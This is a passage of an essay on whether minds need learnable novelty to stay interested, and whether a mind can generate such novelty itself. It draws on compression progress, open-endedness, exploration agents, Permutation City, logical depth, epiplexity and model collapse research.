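Suppose looking up the answer to a puzzle is worth 10 on a given day, and working it out is worth 15 the day after. Ten days in advance, a person values these at about 0.9 and 1.25, so she plans to work it out. When the day comes, she values them at 10 and 7.5, so she looks up the answer instead. This is why Looks thinks people prefer experiences that stop them from using up their progress too quickly, though he offers no experiment to test this. If he is right, people are bad at rationing learnable novelty, but they may still need it to stay interested.

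### Interestingness as a forecast

All these measures have a practical weakness because the learner finds out how much it has learned only after doing the work. Before it found the program, it had no more reason to study pi than to study the random digits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber propose that interestingness is a forecast of how much compression progress a learner will make if it continues. They argue that this is closer to ordinary speech, in which we call something interesting because we feel there is more to learn from it.

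It also explains how people can be interested in noise. A man might spend years looking for a pattern in lottery results because he expects to find one. He is interested even though there is nothing to learn, so he is a counterexample to 1′ as it stands. The premise is safer if it covers only minds that eventually give up hope when they fail.

The forecast is useful only if past progress helps a learner predict future progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber study this by joining the learner's existing data and the new object into one string $x$. They write $K^r(x)$ for the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $r$ steps. As $r$ grows, this length either stays the same or drops, and each drop is a possible discovery. They ask whether someone who has seen the lengths up to some value of $r$ can tell if there will be another drop.

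The answer depends on which strings are common in the learner's world. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three assumptions, or priors, which one can picture as monkeys at a typewriter. For the length prior $L$, a monkey types the string directly. For the algorithmic prior $M$, it types a program that prints the string. For the speed prior $S$, it types both a time limit and a program, and slow programs count for less:

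$$
\begin{aligned}
L(x) &= 2^{-(2|x|+2)} \\
M(x) &= \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|} \\
S(x) &= \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\ \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-(i+|p|)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $p \to_i x$ means that program $p$ prints $x$ in $2^{\,i-|p|}$ steps, so doubling a program's running time halves its weight.

Under the length and algorithmic priors, the chance of another drop is roughly

$$2^{-(t-\hat{m})}$$

where $\hat{m}$ marks the last drop and $t$ marks how far the learner has looked. Both count the bits of pattern in a description, as opposed to bits that merely record random detail. The difference is the stagnation length. Each extra unit of stagnation halves the chance, so after ten units it is down by a factor of about a thousand. The formula leaves out a correction that can be large for long strings. The expected amount of further progress falls in the same way.

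Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove this by counting strings. Let $\hat{k}$ be the length of the shortest description so far. About $2^{\hat{k}-\hat{m}}$ strings match the curve up to $t$ and never drop again, but only about $2^{\hat{k}-t}$ match it and drop later. A later drop means the pattern takes up more of the description, which leaves fewer bits free to vary and so fewer possible strings. The size and number of the earlier discoveries hardly matter.

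The January paper already had the three priors and the exponential decline. A fuller version from May, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), shows how much more progress to expect under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior. If $\hat{k}-t$ is 100 bits, another drop is about 99 times as likely under the algorithmic prior. The drop would also average about 50 bits instead of 2, so the expected progress is about 2,475 times as great.

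The speed prior is the exception, because under it a learner should expect almost no further progress, even just after a discovery. Slow programs are so unlikely under this prior that the learner should assume it has already found the best description.

These results have much less bearing on ordinary working time than they seem to. Converting stagnation length into running time requires the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time any halting program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so one more unit of stagnation can mean an enormous amount of extra computing. A mathematician who has been stuck for a month therefore can't use the formula to decide whether to give up.

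Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested whether the pattern holds on a realistic scale by running every program up to a certain length in three simple systems, stopping each program after 100,000 steps. They ran about 120 million programs in a string-rewriting system, 34 million in Rule 110, which updates a row of cells, and 2.3 billion in Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress remained on average. But the speed prior was less of an exception in these experiments than in the theory, especially for Rule 110. Herrmann and Schmidhuber attribute the extreme theoretical result partly to the busy beaver's enormous running times.

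It is less clear how much this tells us about mathematics. The results concern typical strings under very general priors, and strings exist with almost any pattern of drops. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that a learner that recognises a mathematical proof might reasonably expect steady progress over many drops. They also suggest that the Game of Life, Sandberg's example, may keep yielding new regularities at every scale, in which case a long history of discoveries would be a good sign of more to come. Nobody has yet worked out exactly what a world must be like for this to hold.

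### Novelty and learnability together

A similar idea appears in research on open-endedness, the ability of a system to keep producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, which could be pictures, proofs or aircraft designs. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is novel if

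$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

which means that for an observer who stops learning now, something still harder to predict always lies further ahead. It is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

which means that seeing more of the earlier artifacts always makes a later one easier to predict.

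This is a stricter sense of novelty than the one used here, and it classifies static differently. Static is unpredictable, but it doesn't get *more* unpredictable, so Hughes and colleagues no longer count it as novel once the observer has learned that every picture is equally likely. If someone keeps switching the television to a channel with a different kind of noise, each switch may bring novelty, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the series isn't learnable. The digits of pi also fail, because they are all equally hard to predict for an observer without the program and all perfectly predictable for an observer with it.

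The learnability condition is probably too strict for any real system. A research laboratory would fail it by publishing a single paper that didn't help the observer predict the next one. A weaker condition, that the observer's prediction error falls on average over a long history, would be closer to what people mean.

Because the definition refers to an observer, the same system can be open-ended for one mind and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a series of aircraft designs. A mouse can't learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them, but a student of engineering finds them both new and learnable. It also matters how long the observer watches. A computer agent called AdA, which trained on a huge range of simulated tasks, kept surprising human observers for about a month before the novelty levelled off. Someone who reads ever harder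 Wikipedia articles may find them open-ended until her memory is full. After that she forgets old articles as she reads new ones, and once she has forgotten what a derivative is, the article on the chain rule gets harder to follow again.

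## Whether every intelligence would need novelty

The evidence that interest needs learnable novelty comes from humans and from programs that researchers rewarded for finding it. A mind with a different history might not care about novelty. The outside-supply argument applies to such a mind only if something about intelligence itself makes every mind seek novelty.

### The argument from exploration

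The best candidate is the need to learn:

1. Any agent that learns from experience must divide its effort between exploiting the best option it knows and exploring others.
2. Exploring means seeking something new.
3. So any agent that learns will sometimes get bored with what it knows and go looking for novelty.

The first premise is hard to deny. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the standard example of a row of levers that give different rewards. An agent without enough time to pull them all should try some, learn how much the rewards vary, and then stick to one. Only an agent that already knew every reward would have nothing to explore.

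The second premise is also roughly right. Pulling an old lever again is exploration only if the agent can't yet predict the result, and what a mind can't predict counts as novelty here.

Supporters can add that some knowledge turns out to be useful in ways nobody could foresee. Someone who idly digs at an odd patch of soil may find buried treasure, while an agent that investigated only when it could see the benefit would walk past. A comment on *Against Against Boredom* compares boredom to simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck on one that is merely better than its neighbours. Similarly, a man who leaves a comfortable job because it bores him may have a bad year and then find a much better job. But this comparison supports only temporary boredom, because simulated annealing accepts worse solutions less and less often as it runs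 and eventually settles on one solution.

Yudkowsky replies that an ideal agent could explore without boredom, just because the information was worth more than the resources needed to get it. In *In Praise of Boredom* he argues that evolution gave our ancestors boredom because boredom made them explore, and that we now value a "steady trickle" of novelty for its own sake, much as people enjoy sex while using birth control.

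This reply still holds in the case of the buried treasure. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* explains that an agent could notice that odd things have often proved useful for unexpected reasons, and set aside some effort for investigating them. It might investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom, but dig up discoloured soil only when digging takes little effort. It could even choose what to investigate better than we do. For a long time people were satisfied with the story that Thor throws lightning bolts, and students are often bored by the mathematics that explains lightning.

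### An agent that stops exploring

The same work describes a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It uses up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turns all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it found and eats that until the end of time. A much smaller version of the problem shows when such an agent should switch from trying new recipes to eating the best one.

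Suppose that an agent will eat $n$ more cheesecakes. The tastiness of each recipe is a number between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and the agent can learn the number only by eating. Let $b$ be the tastiness of the best recipe so far. A new recipe will be worth $\tfrac{1}{2}$ on average, so trying one costs the agent $b-\tfrac{1}{2}$ this time. But the new recipe has a probability of $1-b$ of being better, and if it is better, the average improvement is $(1-b)/2$. The agent can then enjoy that improvement $n-1$ more times. It should therefore try something new only if

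$$(n-1)\,\frac{(1-b)^2}{2} > b-\frac{1}{2}$$

which simplifies to

$$b < \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{n}+1}$$

With 10,000 cheesecakes to go, the cut-off is about 0.990. The agent will need about a hundred tries on average to find a recipe that good, and will then eat the same kind of cheesecake roughly 9,900 times. It never goes back to exploring, because the cut-off falls as the end approaches; with a hundred cheesecakes left, a recipe worth 0.91 is good enough. Yudkowsky wonders whether older people tolerate repetition better because they too have less time to use anything they discover.

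The agent loses nothing by its own standards when it stops. Its score is the total tastiness of what it eats, so the last identical cheesecake counts for as much as the first. To make it bored, we would have to change what it wants. For example, if each repeat lowered a recipe's value by 0.01, fifty repeats would make a recipe that started at 0.99 worth less than an average new one.

Some agents would have a reason to explore forever. If the recipes kept changing, the agent would need to keep checking them. If it were immortal and cared equally about every future cheesecake, its cut-off would rise to 1, so it could always justify looking for a slightly better recipe. But this second case depends on perfect patience. An immortal agent that valued each cheesecake just 0.01% less than the one before would stop at the same cut-off as the agent with 10,000 cheesecakes left. Even the perfectly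 patient agent wants better cheesecake rather than novelty, and it would have no reason to keep searching if someone gave it the perfect recipe.

Yudkowsky thinks aliens without our taste for novelty might all spend their lives playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they had ever found. They might leave the search for a better game to nonconscious machines.

He also notes that humans want novelty only at a middle level. Nobody minds breathing the same way every day, and a scientist doesn't tire of changing her beliefs to fit the evidence. He describes a conscious chess program that is perfectly happy, because every game is different, until it watches its own code and sees the same few steps repeated in every game. Other minds might want novelty at a different level. Aliens who counted a game as new whenever its pixels were a slightly different shade could have endless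 novelty that would seem like repetition to us.

One commenter doubted that even humans value novelty in Yudkowsky's sense, since many people seem happy to keep winning the same way year after year and want a new car mainly for status. Another replied that these people's lives vary more than they appear to, and that they would find the repetition of a video game unbearable. O'Brien's experiments with repeated games and films partly support the second commenter.

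### Replacing the human criterion of interest

An agent that explores without curiosity shows that intelligent behaviour doesn't require interest, but not that a mind could be interested without novelty. Bostrom argued for something close to that second possibility in 1997. He guessed that the feeling of interest comes from a fairly small part of the brain, perhaps in the limbic system, where electrical stimulation can also produce intense hunger or make everything look small. A physicist may get the feeling from a formula because she understands its significance, but in principle an electrode could produce it too.

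On Bostrom's account, certain things interest us only because finding them interesting helped our ancestors survive on the African savanna. A different criterion could replace ours, even one on which "*every* idea is highly interesting". A mind with that criterion could think about two plus two forever, though it might accomplish little else. Bostrom expected future beings to set their curiosity at whatever level best served their other goals, and he didn't predict that any would choose this criterion. If they also wanted pleasure, they could switch it on directly.

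Bostrom may well be right about the feeling of interest. But interest, as defined here, also draws a mind to find out more. An electrode that made an old idea feel fascinating might only lead the mind to enjoy the idea.

### Peer and the table legs

*Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), a novel about people who live on as software, describes in detail a mind whose criterion for interest can be replaced. A character called Peer lets a supervising program, his exoself, give him a new passion at random intervals. He has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that, he studied higher mathematics and proved several new results in group theory. He had also written more than three hundred comic operas and spent 67 years studying the human brain.

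Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. He objects in *Complex Novelty* that Peer can't learn anything from the latest table leg that he didn't learn from the 162,328 before it, and that a mind that changes so little is "scarcely experiencing time". One reader defended the hobby by supposing that Peer finds something unexpected at leg 89,402, such as things crawling in the wood, and has to revise his whole theory of table legs. But Peer would then be learning something new, so this defence can't show that he could be interested without novelty.

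Peer seems interested in table legs, not just compelled, because compulsion usually involves conflict. A man who checks the stove for the ninth time wishes he could stop, whereas Peer chose his arrangement and is glad of the result. A program gave him his love of table legs, but evolution gave us our curiosity without our choosing it, and we don't usually call that compulsion.

Still, "interested" isn't quite the right word for Peer either. When he studied mathematics, he read the textbooks and then proved things that weren't in them, so he clearly wanted to find out more. In the workshop he mostly looks forward to reaching a number. He seems absorbed and satisfied, like the pianist who has nothing left to learn about her piece.

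If so, Peer is not a counterexample to premise 1. But he makes the outside-supply argument much less worrying. The worry was that a mind without novelty would get bored, and Peer is content even though table legs no longer offer him anything new.

Another episode in the novel is a more serious problem for the argument. Peer is climbing down an endless skyscraper in a loop that lasts fifteen minutes of his time. On each round he notices that the clouds are frozen, wonders why, remembers that he designed them that way and admires his ingenuity. He has weakened his short-term memory so that he recalls the earlier rounds only vaguely, and his thoughts lead him back to where he began. He designed his simulated brain so that it "would simply follow its internal logic", so nothing forces him along.

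Peer does seem to be interested when the clouds puzzle him, and this could repeat for ever. The outside-supply argument fails for him whether or not we count his discovery as new. If we compare it with everything he has ever met, it isn't new, and premise 1 is false. It is new compared with what he can now remember or predict, but then premise 2 is false, because he arranged the supply himself. Peer is fictional, but a forgetful program in a loop is clearly possible, and the robot that keeps relearning the same two rooms is a simple example.

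In *Attempting Immortality*, a study of the novel, Farnell (2000) notes that Peer becomes an "endless series of people" with only a thread of memory between them, and suggests that he may have crossed the line between transforming himself and dying. If so, replacing a mind's criterion of interest would replace the mind itself rather than keep it interested. According to the *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom has since suggested a gentler method, changing our criteria a little whenever we run out of interesting things. Small changes make it easier to believe that the same person continues, although enough of them could still leave that person absorbed in making table legs, as Peer was.

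A mind that could make such a change might refuse to. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* gives the example of an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It would turn down a chance to love discovery, even if it knew it would be happy afterwards, because there would be fewer cubes. Someone who loves discovery has the same kind of reason to turn down Peer's exoself. So Yudkowsky can be right not to want our criterion replaced even if Bostrom is right that it could be.

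### Intelligence defined by interest

Some writers think that all this leaves out what matters most about intelligence. In *Intelligence Reconsidered* (2017), Venkatesh Rao defines intelligence as "the ability to think interesting thoughts". He contrasts functional thinking, which stops once it has served its purpose, with autotelic thinking, which people do because they enjoy it. He also comes very close to the outside-supply argument, writing that interestingness seems to depend on novelty and that an intelligence cannot make novelty for itself "as far as we know", although mathematics might be an exception.

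Rao expects a mediocre thinker who finds her thoughts interesting to get more thinking done than a brilliant one who doesn't, because the first will carry on until she is tired or bored, while the second will try to finish as quickly as possible. This is plausible for humans, but an agent with a very demanding goal might think for a long time without enjoying it.

Rao's claim about novelty covers only autotelic minds, which he defines by their enjoyment of interesting thoughts. He also describes functional intelligence, and his example is the sea squirt, which uses its brain to find a rock to settle on and then eats the brain. He allows that a functional intelligence could solve very complex problems without ever seeking novelty for its own sake.

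Goertzel (2015) argues in *Superintelligence* that an AI which always had to maximise its original goal could never develop as a child does. In his view, a child develops by "becoming interested in fundamentally different things" as well as by learning more facts and skills. He also expects such an AI to lose any struggle for power, because its rivals could create successors quite unlike themselves. He gives little weight to minds that are possible only in principle, since the laws of thermodynamics also allow your head to reassemble itself as a robotic three-headed chicken, and nobody worries about that.

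In a 2012 dialogue, Muehlhauser asked Goertzel why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and drop it, when keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it. Goertzel answered mainly that "optimizing" might be a poor description of what such a mind does. That may be true of many minds, but it doesn't explain why a mind that does optimise would drop its final goal.

Goertzel has a better case if the question is which minds will exist. People will build and teach the first advanced AIs, which might well pick up an interest in new things. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* also allows that training could turn a useful habit of exploring into something an AI values for its own sake, as evolution did with us. But the outside-supply argument is about every mind, so it isn't enough for curious minds to be common. Competition might not even favour curiosity, since a mind could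 design a very different successor just because it calculated that the successor would win.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, try to map the whole range of possible minds. They represent a mind $x$ and a piece of information $y$ as strings, and define a function that is true when processing $y$ is fun for $x$. In symbols, their rule is roughly

$$\text{fun}(x,y) = \text{access}(x,y) \land \big(\text{new}(x,y) \lor \text{enjoys}(x,y)\big)$$

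The mind must be able to turn the information into knowledge. It must also either never have done so before, which they call novelty fun, or enjoy the process regardless, which they call process fun. A biologist who discovers a beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Their example of process fun is Euler, who found a new proof that there are infinitely many primes about two thousand years after Euclid proved it. But Euler's proof was new, so he still had novelty in the sense used here. A better example is a mind they describe whose altered reward circuits would make endless dishwashing continuous fun.

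The rule implies that every new piece of accessible information is fun, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy say that many novelties are boring. It also rules out a mind that learns without ever having fun, which they consider possible. To repair the rule, they would have to add a condition about whether the mind cares about novelty, which is the point in dispute.

They also argue that, since the space of minds contains every possible cognitive algorithm, some minds must have fun in ways that have nothing to do with novelty. This doesn't follow, because an infinite collection need not contain everything one can describe. The set of even numbers, for example, is infinite but contains no odd numbers. Still, it's hard to see what would make such a mind impossible, and Peer in his workshop is a fairly coherent example of one.

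Novelty is necessary for interest in only one of the three senses, the psychological one. Humans mostly need novelty to stay interested because of how we evolved. It isn't necessary for every possible mind, since a mind can explore without valuing novelty, be content without it, or keep forgetting what it has learned. Nor is it necessary by definition, as the example of the man searching the same drawer for his keys shows.

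If a mind of any kind wants to find things out, remembers what it learns and eventually gives up when it learns nothing more, it will stay interested only as long as it keeps finding new things it can learn.

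## Whether a mind can produce novelty from within

A mind of that kind has to look outside itself only if premise 2 is true. The repaired premise is that a mind cannot produce *learnable* novelty for itself. The sudoku solver seems to be a counterexample, since half an hour of thinking produces a finished grid that is new to the solver. However, two mathematical results appear to show that thinking adds almost nothing to what a mind already has, and a defender of the premise can use them to argue that the solver had the finished grid from the start.

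### Two limits on what thinking can add

The data-processing inequality comes from Claude Shannon's theory of information, which measures information by how much uncertainty it removes. Let $W$ be some part of the world, $X$ the data a mind has collected about it, and $Y$ anything the mind works out from $X$. Then

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

where $I(X;W)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. Suppose a friend tosses ten fair coins in the next room and calls out the first six results. The listener now has six bits of information about the tosses, and no amount of clever thinking will give her a seventh. Guessing at random doesn't help either, because the inequality also covers processes that use chance.

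The other limit concerns Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a process starts in state $x$ and applies a rule $f$ to it $t$ times. We can write a program for the result in four parts: a shortest program for $x$, a shortest program for $f$, the number $t$, and some fixed instructions for applying $f$ to $x$ that many times and printing what comes out. Writing $t$ takes about $\log_2 t$ bits, plus about $2\log_2\log_2 t$ to mark where the number ends. If the fixed instructions take $c$ bits, then

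$$K(f^t(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + \log_2 t + 2\log_2\log_2 t + c$$

because the shortest program for the result can't be longer than this one.

A random starting pattern on a Game of Life grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells takes about a million bits to describe. The rule takes 18 bits, one for each combination of a live or dead cell with zero to eight live neighbours. For a run of a trillion steps, the number of steps $t$ takes about 40 bits, plus 11 to mark where the number ends. A program that prints every stage is hardly longer than one that prints only the last, so the whole history of $10^{18}$ cell states has a Kolmogorov complexity of little more than a million bits.

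A sealed mind that follows fixed rules is in the same position. Its starting state includes all its memories and habits, and everything it will ever think follows from that state. Letting it think for $10^{100}$ steps instead of a trillion adds only about 300 bits of information. This is the strongest form of premise 2. A source of random digits would add more information without adding anything to learn.

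In *The Novelty Incubation Hypothesis*, civilizations seed universes because they need outsiders, having exhausted what the paper calls "deterministic knowledge". These universes are not simulations of the civilizations' own past. The paper also offers an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. They may be watching us out of curiosity, and presumably they keep quiet to avoid influencing us.

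But this plan runs into the same limit. If a seeded universe follows fixed laws from a starting state that its makers chose, its whole history has hardly more Kolmogorov complexity than the laws and the starting state. The makers might still learn something by watching it, but that would mean computation alone can produce something new to them, and they could have done the computing themselves. If the universe contains chance events, they could also have generated random events themselves. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the makers are too fixed in their habits to think as strangers do. That may be true of some minds, but it doesn't follow from any limit on information.

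### How a deduction can be news

Neither limit accounts for the work of getting from one description to another. Solving a sudoku, for example, means getting from the clues to the finished grid, and that work seems to teach the solver something.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called a version of this problem the "scandal of deduction" in the early 1970s. People learn things from proofs, but if information consists of ruling out possibilities, the conclusion of a valid argument adds no information to its premises, because it rules out nothing that they left open.

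At any party of six, there are three guests who all know one another or three who are all strangers. This is true of all 32,768 possible patterns of acquaintance among six guests, but with five guests, 12 of the 1,024 patterns contain no such trio. To see why six is enough, suppose Ana is one of the guests. Among the other five, there must be at least three she knows or at least three she doesn't. If she knows three, and any two of them know each other, those two and Ana all know one another. If no two of them do, the three are all strangers. The same argument works, with acquaintances and strangers swapped, if there are three she doesn't know.

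Hintikka distinguished two kinds of information to explain what such a proof achieves. Depth information counts only genuine possibilities. This party was never possible, so the proof adds no depth information. Surface information also counts descriptions whose contradictions are still hidden at a given level of analysis. That level depends roughly on how many individuals one considers together. The proof removes one of these descriptions, so surface information increases.

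This explains how a proof can inform someone, but it works only for logic that uses words like "all" and "some" to talk about individuals and their relations. For statements built from "and", "or" and "not", Hintikka's two measures agree and deduction adds no information, because a truth table exposes every contradiction mechanically. But one can write a sudoku this way, with a separate statement for each digit in each square. That takes 729 statements, so the truth table has about $10^{219}$ rows. Writing out that table is possible in principle, but no real solver could do it, so a measure on which she learns nothing doesn't describe her.

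### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist, proposed in 1988 to count the work itself. The logical depth of a string is the time that a nearly shortest program takes to produce it:

$$\text{depth}_s(x) = \min\{\,\text{time}(p) : U(p)=x,\ |p| \le K(x)+s\,\}$$

where $s$ is a small allowance for programs slightly longer than the shortest. A thousand sevens are shallow, since a short program prints them at once. Random digits are shallow too, because their shortest program simply contains the digits and prints them. Bennett's example of something deeper was an almanac of the positions of the moon and planets. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner a great deal of calculation.

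Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe depth using the time-limited complexity $K^r(x)$. An object is deep if the shortest description a learner can find keeps getting shorter even after a very long time. Bennett showed that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. A sealed mind can therefore make deep things, but only by spending time on them. This is compatible with the limit on Kolmogorov complexity, which hardly rises no matter how long the mind works.

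Depth measures how much computation it takes to produce a string, though, and that doesn't guarantee a pattern. A slow program that scrambles its input could produce a very deep string that looks exactly like static to any reader.

### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that excludes such scrambling. The paper starts from the apparent paradox that deterministic processes cannot create information, yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms. Its other main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes and the training program is short, yet training produced a network with tens of millions of parameters that plays better than any human. By the Kolmogorov bound, that network contains little more information than the rules and the training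 program.

Finzi and colleagues resolve the paradox by limiting the observer's computing time. Let $X$ be the data and $\mathcal{P}_T$ the set of programs that can, within $T$ steps, both generate samples and calculate how probable any given data are. Choose the program that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \underset{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\ \Big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

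The two parts of that description are

$$S_T(X) = |P^*| \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P^*(X)}\big]$$

$S_T$ is the epiplexity, the amount of pattern this observer can extract. $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, the amount that remains unpredictable. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program for them assigns every sequence the same probability. A string of sevens has little of either. Epiplexity is high only when a long program makes the data so much easier to predict that the gain outweighs the program's length.

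Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up how much each prediction error during training exceeds the final error. If a network's errors on successive examples are 10, 6, 3, 1 and 1 bits, the estimate is $9+5+2=16$ bits. On static the error never falls, so the estimate is zero.

For their main experiment, Finzi and colleagues used a more rigorous method and some of the simplest deterministic processes. Each process updates a row of 64 cells whose values are 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule. The researchers trained language models to take a row and predict the row 48 steps later, then estimated the information in 100 million cells of output.

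| Rule | Next value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's value | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | High | Low |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

The Kolmogorov bound is equally low for all these processes. Given the starting row, each adds at most eight bits for the rule and about six for the number of steps, apart from overheads. But the models learned very different amounts from them. Rule 15 only shifts the row sideways and swaps zeros and ones, so after 48 steps the original pattern reappears in a different place. The models soon learned this. They made no progress on rule 30, but they kept improving on rule 54 as they used more computing power, because rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide in regular ways.

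Rule 30 behaves much like a pseudorandom generator, and Finzi and colleagues prove that good generators supply nothing to learn. Suppose a generator stretches a random seed of $k$ bits into $n$ bits, and no efficient test can tell its output from true randomness except with a tiny advantage $\varepsilon$. For an efficient observer, the output satisfies

$$H > n - 2 - n\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad S \le c + n\varepsilon$$

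for some constant $c$. The reason is that any efficient program that predicted the output better than chance would itself be a test for telling it from randomness. The observer can therefore do no better than a very short program that treats all strings as equally likely. If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, then the output contains only 256 bits by Shannon's measure. An observer without the seed nevertheless faces about a million unpredictable bits with no usable pattern. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, although modern cryptography depends on them.

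Computation can create novelty, but much of it may be useless. The same is true of novelty from the outside world. When Finzi and colleagues analysed a large collection of web text, the patterns their models could extract made up only a tiny fraction of its information.

Even rearranging old data can make more of it learnable. Finzi and colleagues trained models on online chess games written in two ways. In one version, the moves came before the final position, so a model could work out the position simply by tracking the moves. In the other, the position came first, and the model had to work out how the game might have reached it. With enough computing power, models extracted more structure from the second version. After some extra training, the two kinds of model did equally well on chess puzzles, but those that had seen the position first were much better at judging which side was ahead.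 A person who works backwards through a proof she already knows is doing something similar.

*Financial Epiplexity (2026)*, which applies the measure to markets, notes that a simulator's output may teach a learner a great deal, but that the output's epiplexity can fall sharply if the learner has the simulator's code. This is a problem for the appeal to mathematics, because a mathematician has the axioms and rules of inference from the start, whereas the models in the main experiment had to discover their rule from examples.

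However, having the code removes the need to learn only if one has enough computing power to run it. In another experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others first wrote out the row after every fourth step. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and they learned more about the moving shapes as computing power grew. Above a certain threshold, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned the simple rule and applied it repeatedly. Below the threshold that wasn't practical, so a model had to learn about the shapes instead. Someone who knows the rules of the Game of Life but can't run a million steps in her head has the same reason to study gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid.

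This defeats the strong version of premise 2, at least for minds with limited computing power. The weak version, that a mind eventually runs out, is much harder to refute. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit as data get longer, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But they guarantee only logarithmic growth, so making the data a million times longer might add about 20 bits. Their proof also builds a secret key into the source of the data, and the key gets longer as the data do, so the proof doesn't show that one fixed set of rules can supply new patterns forever.

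They do think the epiplexity of a program's output can probably exceed the program's length by any amount, but they haven't proved it. An experiment with sequences of 512 symbols shows how the excess can arise. A table of probabilities determined which of eight symbols would come next, and the models could see only part of the table. They learned to look up the visible probabilities and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. The program that generated the sequences never estimated anything, so the models had to learn a skill it didn't contain.

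### Learning from one's own output

Defenders of premise 2 can reply that systems that learn from their own output get worse in practice. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures (2026)* uses "model collapse" for the decline in generative models as developers train each generation on more and more output from earlier ones, and describes recovery as nearly impossible.

One cause is that a finite sample can miss rare events. If a model gives an event a probability of 1% and produces 100 examples to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the event. In that case, a successor that only copies the frequencies in the examples will never produce it, and neither will any later generation trained the same way.

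The outcome depends a good deal on how the training works. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning? (2026)*, collapse is severe when all the training data come from the previous model, but researchers have proved for many kinds of model that mixing in real data reduces it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that the share of real data can even shrink towards zero. In their simple model, if the share in round $s$ is $\alpha_s$, the fraction of the original error left after $t$ rounds is

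$$\beta_t = \prod_{s<t}(1-\alpha_s)$$

If the share of real data falls each round from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a thousandth of the error is left after 999 rounds, when the share is 0.1%. If the share falls from 1/4 to 1/8, 1/16 and so on, about 58% of the error is never removed.

None of this helps the critic of premise 2, since real data are the outside supply that the premise requires. Checking the model's output is more promising. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained a model on 500 images of handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. In each round, a separate checker picked out the most realistic 10% of the new images. The best result scored 21.17 on a measure where lower is better, close to the 17.56 of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the checker, the images became much worse.

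But the strongest checker had itself learned from 60,000 real images. In a linear model, Yi and colleagues prove that repeated checking pulls the learner towards whatever the checker believes:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta^k-\theta_c\rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta^0-\theta_c\rVert^2 + \text{noise}$$

Here $\hat\theta^k$ is the learner's estimate after $k$ rounds, $\theta_c$ is the centre of the checker's beliefs and $\rho$ is less than 1. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the first term shrinks to about 0.02% of its original size in 40 rounds. The noise also disappears if the amount of checked data keeps growing. A biased checker can therefore improve a learner for a while and then hold it back or make it worse. On this evidence, a defender of premise 2 can argue that the learner's novelty came from outside, through the checker.

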